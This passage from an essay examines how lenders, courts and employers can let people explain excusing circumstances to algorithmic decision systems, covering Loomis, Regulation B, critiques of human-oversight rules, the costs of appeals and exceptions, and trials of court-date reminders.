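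*Loomis* is less demanding than *Woodson*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court required that a jury be free to consider the defendant's circumstances before imposing a death sentence. In *Loomis*, the court accepted the use of the score as long as the judge was free to disagree with it. The ruling does not settle what happens if judges rarely disagree with the score, or disagree for bad reasons.

Credit law is more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. In a case like GH's, the reason would probably be something like "past delinquency", which is accurate but doesn't mention her partner.

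A less well-known part of Regulation B would help GH more. A lender that considers an applicant's credit history must also consider, if she asks, any information she presents to show that the history doesn't accurately reflect her creditworthiness. This comes close to a right to be treated as an exception, and the rule long predates the debate about AI. GH could send her letter, and the lender would have to take it into account. But because the rule is about creditworthiness, not blame, it would help GH, whose prospects had improved, much more than an equally blameless woman still living with a controlling partner.

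In September 2026, California adopted a law that bars employers from leaving decisions to fire workers to AI alone. Dismissal raises the same problem as lending, since a record of absences does not show why a worker was absent. A ban on AI-only decisions puts a manager in a position to ask the worker why, but it does not ensure that the manager will accept the answer.

### A person or an empathic person

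None of these rules requires empathy, and most require only a human with enough authority to disagree. The right to express a point of view comes nearest to what D'Cruz and colleagues want, but a reviewer can hear someone's point of view without trying to imagine what it is like to hold it.

Legislators have a practical reason for stopping there. A court can check whether a clerk read GH's letter, how long he spent on it, whether he was allowed to approve her and what reasons he wrote down, but it can't check whether he felt some of her fear. A law that required empathy would probably push institutions to produce evidence of it, such as sympathetic phrases in refusal letters. D'Cruz and colleagues themselves warn against systems that only appear to empathise, because people may trust them too much.

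Part of their standard could still become law. They write that anyone who assesses trustworthiness should be able to "slow down" and take up the other person's perspective. Regulators can't enforce perspective-taking, but they could set a minimum time for each review, or require the reviewer to contact the applicant before confirming a refusal. Earlier evidence suggests that contact may be more useful, since people learned more about others by talking to them than by imagining their perspective.

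### Whether oversight rules make weak tools respectable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on abilities that people mostly lack. Experiments show that people both defer to algorithms and override them when they shouldn't, and explanations and training have not reliably fixed this.

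He thinks the failure matters because the rules let an agency make a doubtful tool acceptable by promising that a human will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the official at the end of the process takes the blame, although the agency's leaders and the developer chose the tool. In *Loomis*, for example, the court recognised serious doubts about COMPAS and answered them largely by relying on the judge's discretion.

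Green proposes a system he calls institutional oversight, which reverses the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, with evidence from experiments. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that the people who oversee AI are unreliable, but thinks institutions can surround them with checks, as democracies have long done with fallible people in powerful positions. He argues that people who take part in making a decision need different safeguards from people who correct it afterwards. For example, a clerk who signs off every loan takes part in the decision, while one who hears appeals corrects it.

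Green's criticism is strongest against rules that rely on a human to spot a system's errors. It applies less to the right to contest a decision, which relies on the fact that the person affected often knows something the institution doesn't. GH needed a clerk who would read her letter and could act on it, even if that clerk couldn't detect flaws in a credit model.

A more general reply is that unaided humans should face Green's test too. The New York judges would have had trouble showing that their way of deciding bail worked. If a court drops a tool because nobody can prove that the oversight works, defendants will depend on judges whose decisions nobody has tested either. Green could answer that a court has options besides a bad tool and a bad status quo, such as changing the law or jailing fewer people. That is true, but a court administrator choosing a procedure for next month may not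 have those options.

Green seems right that the words "human oversight" guarantee very little. The Dane County trial is the kind of evidence he asks for, and it found little sign that the judge knew when to depart from the PSA. But some human roles may guarantee more than others. An institution can put a person in at least four roles, and the excuses that person hears about depend on the role.

### Putting excuses into the rules

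The first role for human empathy comes before any application arrives, when people decide which circumstances should count. In 2019, Maine passed a law much like the credit-report amnesty that D'Cruz and colleagues imagine. If a borrower gives a credit bureau documentation that a debt resulted from economic abuse, the bureau must investigate and, if it agrees, remove the debt from her report. The state's definition of economic abuse includes withholding access to money, as happened to GH. A 2021 federal law does something similar for victims of human trafficking.

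Such rules cover common excuses that can be documented, and once written, they cost little to apply to each case. The main costs are checking documents and any losses on loans that go bad because the lender could no longer see a past default that would have shown the risk.

The rules still miss unforeseen and undocumented excuses, and a broader rule doesn't fully solve this. If Maine accepted a borrower's word alone, it would help more women whose partners left no evidence, but also people who made up their stories. Lenders might then trust credit reports less. A rule can also become an obstacle if a clerk treats the listed excuses as the only valid ones.

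### Signing off every case

A lender could instead have an employee approve every decision before it takes effect. The employee could take into account any excuse he learns about, but if he sees only the credit file the software used, he'll have no more information about GH than the software did.

Time is the other difficulty. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year, its software would refuse 2,000 of them, and the lender can pay for 500 hours of review.

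| Cases that a person reviews | Number | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| Every refusal | 2,000 | 15 minutes |
| Cases the model finds uncertain | 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| Appeals, if one in five refused people appeals | 400 | 75 minutes |

Three minutes is enough to glance at a file and agree with the software. Most of the review time would also go to people the software had already approved, who don't need to explain themselves. An employee who wants to finish the pile will learn that agreeing is quicker, because disagreeing requires a written justification.

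Having a person sign off on every decision also lets that person's faults affect any of the 10,000 cases. An employee who dislikes applicants from another region, as many bail judges apparently distrusted out-of-state defendants, can refuse people the software would have accepted. The lender could prevent this by letting reviewers approve applicants but not refuse them. It would then have no reason to send them applications the software had already approved.

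Reviewing every case makes more sense when there are few cases and a wrong decision would do severe harm. A parole board may hear a few dozen prisoners in a week, and few people would want software to keep a man in prison without anyone looking at his file.

### Cases the model finds uncertain

Developers can have the software decide cases where its forecast is certain and pass the rest to a person. For some purposes, this is an efficient use of reviewers' limited attention. A forecast might be uncertain because a loan applicant's risk is close to the threshold, or because few earlier borrowers resembled her. If the software referred cases for the second reason, reviewers would often see people with little credit history, and a reviewer who asked them for rent receipts might well improve the forecast.

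But an excusing circumstance doesn't necessarily make a model's estimate uncertain. Suppose the lender's records include 10,000 earlier borrowers with three missed payments and an otherwise ordinary file, of whom 3,000 later defaulted. For an applicant like them, the model estimates a 30% risk of default, and with so many cases the estimate is precise to within about one percentage point. If the lender refuses applicants whose risk is above 20%, this is a clear refusal. GH's file looks just like theirs because it omits the fact that sets her apart, so the model doesn't flag her case and no reviewer reads her letter.

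Recording the abuse might not help either, since the model's forecast could be just as certain after taking it into account. The model's uncertainty is about what GH will do, so it doesn't indicate how to judge what she did in light of her excuse.

The method is therefore useful for improving forecasts but poorly suited to finding out whether someone has an excuse. It can also mislead an institution about its own performance, because the reviewers will see many difficult cases and may conclude that everyone who needed human review received it. A lender that used it would have to add a way for people whose cases were classed as "certain" to speak up.

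### Appeals from people who were refused

In an appeal system, the software decides first, and anyone it refuses can ask to explain their circumstances to a person. GH knows she has an excuse and the lender doesn't, so appeals use what applicants know to select cases for human review. They can reveal excuses nobody anticipated, and because only some people appeal, the reviewer has time to phone a support worker or trace where the maternity pay went.

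The weakness is that many people with good excuses won't appeal. In American health insurance, for example, KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov refused in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. The people who appealed probably had better cases than average, so insurers may have been wrong less often about the other claims, but it is hard to believe that fewer than 1% of the refusals were worth appealing. A woman who has just escaped an abusive partner may have even less energy to appeal than a patient with a medical bill.

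A lender can address this by giving the actual reason for the refusal, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria and Regulation B encourage, and putting one question next to it: "Was there a reason for these missed payments that we should know about?" The applicant could answer on the same form, without a separate procedure. More people would then respond, including more with invented stories, and the lender would have to spend more on checking.

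Appeals favour people who write well, and reviewers may believe some groups more readily than others. Appeals also correct only mistaken refusals, since people don't appeal against loans they should not have been given.

A borrower who waits two weeks for a second answer may lose the house she wanted, but a defendant who spends that time in jail has already suffered much of the harm the appeal was supposed to prevent. He therefore needs the chance to explain before the judge detains him. The court could ask the man with one missed hearing about it at the start of his bail hearing, and reserve its longer hearings for people the judge is inclined to jail.

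### What exceptions cost

However a lender finds people with good excuses, it has to decide how much it will pay to accept them. By the threshold formula, a lender that gains £1,000 when a borrower repays and loses £4,000 on a default breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. It likewise breaks even on the exceptions it makes when 80% of those borrowers repay.

| Share of 100 exceptions who repay | Gain from those who repay | Loss from those who default | Result |
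|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | £85,000 | £60,000 | £25,000 profit |
| 80% | £80,000 | £80,000 | £0 |
| 75% | £75,000 | £100,000 | £25,000 loss |
| 70% | £70,000 | £120,000 | £50,000 loss |

Each percentage point in the repayment rate is worth £5,000. If 70% of all the refused applicants would have repaid, reviewers who accepted the most touching letters might do no better than that. In that case, 100 exceptions would cost £50,000. Reviewers who picked out the applicants whose troubles were over could make a profit.

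Reviewing appeals also costs money. If the lender hears 300 appeals at £50 each to find its 100 exceptions, it spends £15,000, and 83% of those exceptions must repay to cover that cost.

A lender might decide that fairness is worth a loss. At a 75% repayment rate, each exception costs an average of £250. The total of £25,000 comes to a little over £3 for each of the 8,000 applicants the software approved. Many customers would probably accept that if they knew they could be heard in the same way one day. But for the 25 borrowers who default, a smaller loan or a delayed decision might have been kinder.

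A manager can also use these figures to check the reviewers' decisions. If 78% of the borrowers accepted as exceptions repay, the lender is giving up a little money to be fair. If only 60% repay, the reviewers are either believing too many stories or accepting people who are blameless but still in trouble. The repayment rate doesn't show which, so the lender would have to reread the letters and find out what happened to the borrowers.

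Bail has no agreed way to weigh such outcomes against each other. A court can count the hearings missed by defendants it released as exceptions, but people will disagree about how many missed hearings are worth accepting to spare one person an undeserved month in jail.

### Using the forecast to offer help

In all four arrangements, somebody still has to judge whether an excuse is good enough. An institution can avoid some of these judgements by using the forecast to decide whom to help, as D'Cruz and colleagues suggest. The best evidence for this approach comes from reminders about court dates.

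In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah report two studies of people in New York City who had received a summons for a minor offence. A redesigned form, which made the date and place of the hearing easier to find, reduced missed hearings by 13%. In a randomised trial, text reminders reduced them by 21%. The researchers estimate that the changes prevented about 30,000 arrest warrants over three years.

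They also asked people why defendants miss court. Members of the public saw missed hearings as more deliberate than justice system professionals did, and those who saw them as deliberate were more inclined to punish. The trial suggests the professionals were closer to the truth, since a text message can't do much to bring back someone determined to stay away.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ran a similar trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California (*Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, 2025). Some clients got extra reminders by text message, which cost almost nothing. Courts issued warrants for missed hearings against 12.1% of clients without the extra reminders and 9.7% of those who got them. The share jailed over a missed hearing was 6.6% without the extra reminders and 5.2% with them, a difference of about 14 people per 1,000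 clients.

The evidence for help with transport is weaker so far. Brough and colleagues (2022) gave free public transport to a random selection of public defender clients in the Seattle area and did not find a clear reduction in missed hearings. The pilot was small, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A free bus ticket may also do little for someone who can't leave work or find childcare.

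None of these trials used a risk score to choose whom to help. A court doesn't need one for text messages, since it can send them to everybody. A score becomes useful when the help is expensive. Of 1,000 released defendants scored by the tool described earlier, 150 would miss court, and 57 of those 150 would be among the 200 with the highest scores. If a taxi ride prevents a quarter of missed hearings, rides for all 1,000 would prevent about 38, or one missed hearing for every 27 rides. Rides for the top 200 would prevent about 14, or one for every 14 rides.

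The court would waste only some fares on the 143 people in that group who would have come back anyway. A forecast too weak to justify jailing anyone can therefore still be good enough for offering help. The court could do even better by asking people what they need.

This approach won't satisfy every demand that D'Cruz and colleagues make. A defendant who comes to court only because he got a reminder on his phone, much like the friend who drove to the airport only because he happened to hear the radio, has not shown that anyone should trust him more. But the court holds its hearing, the defendant keeps his job and his liberty, and nobody has had to judge his character.
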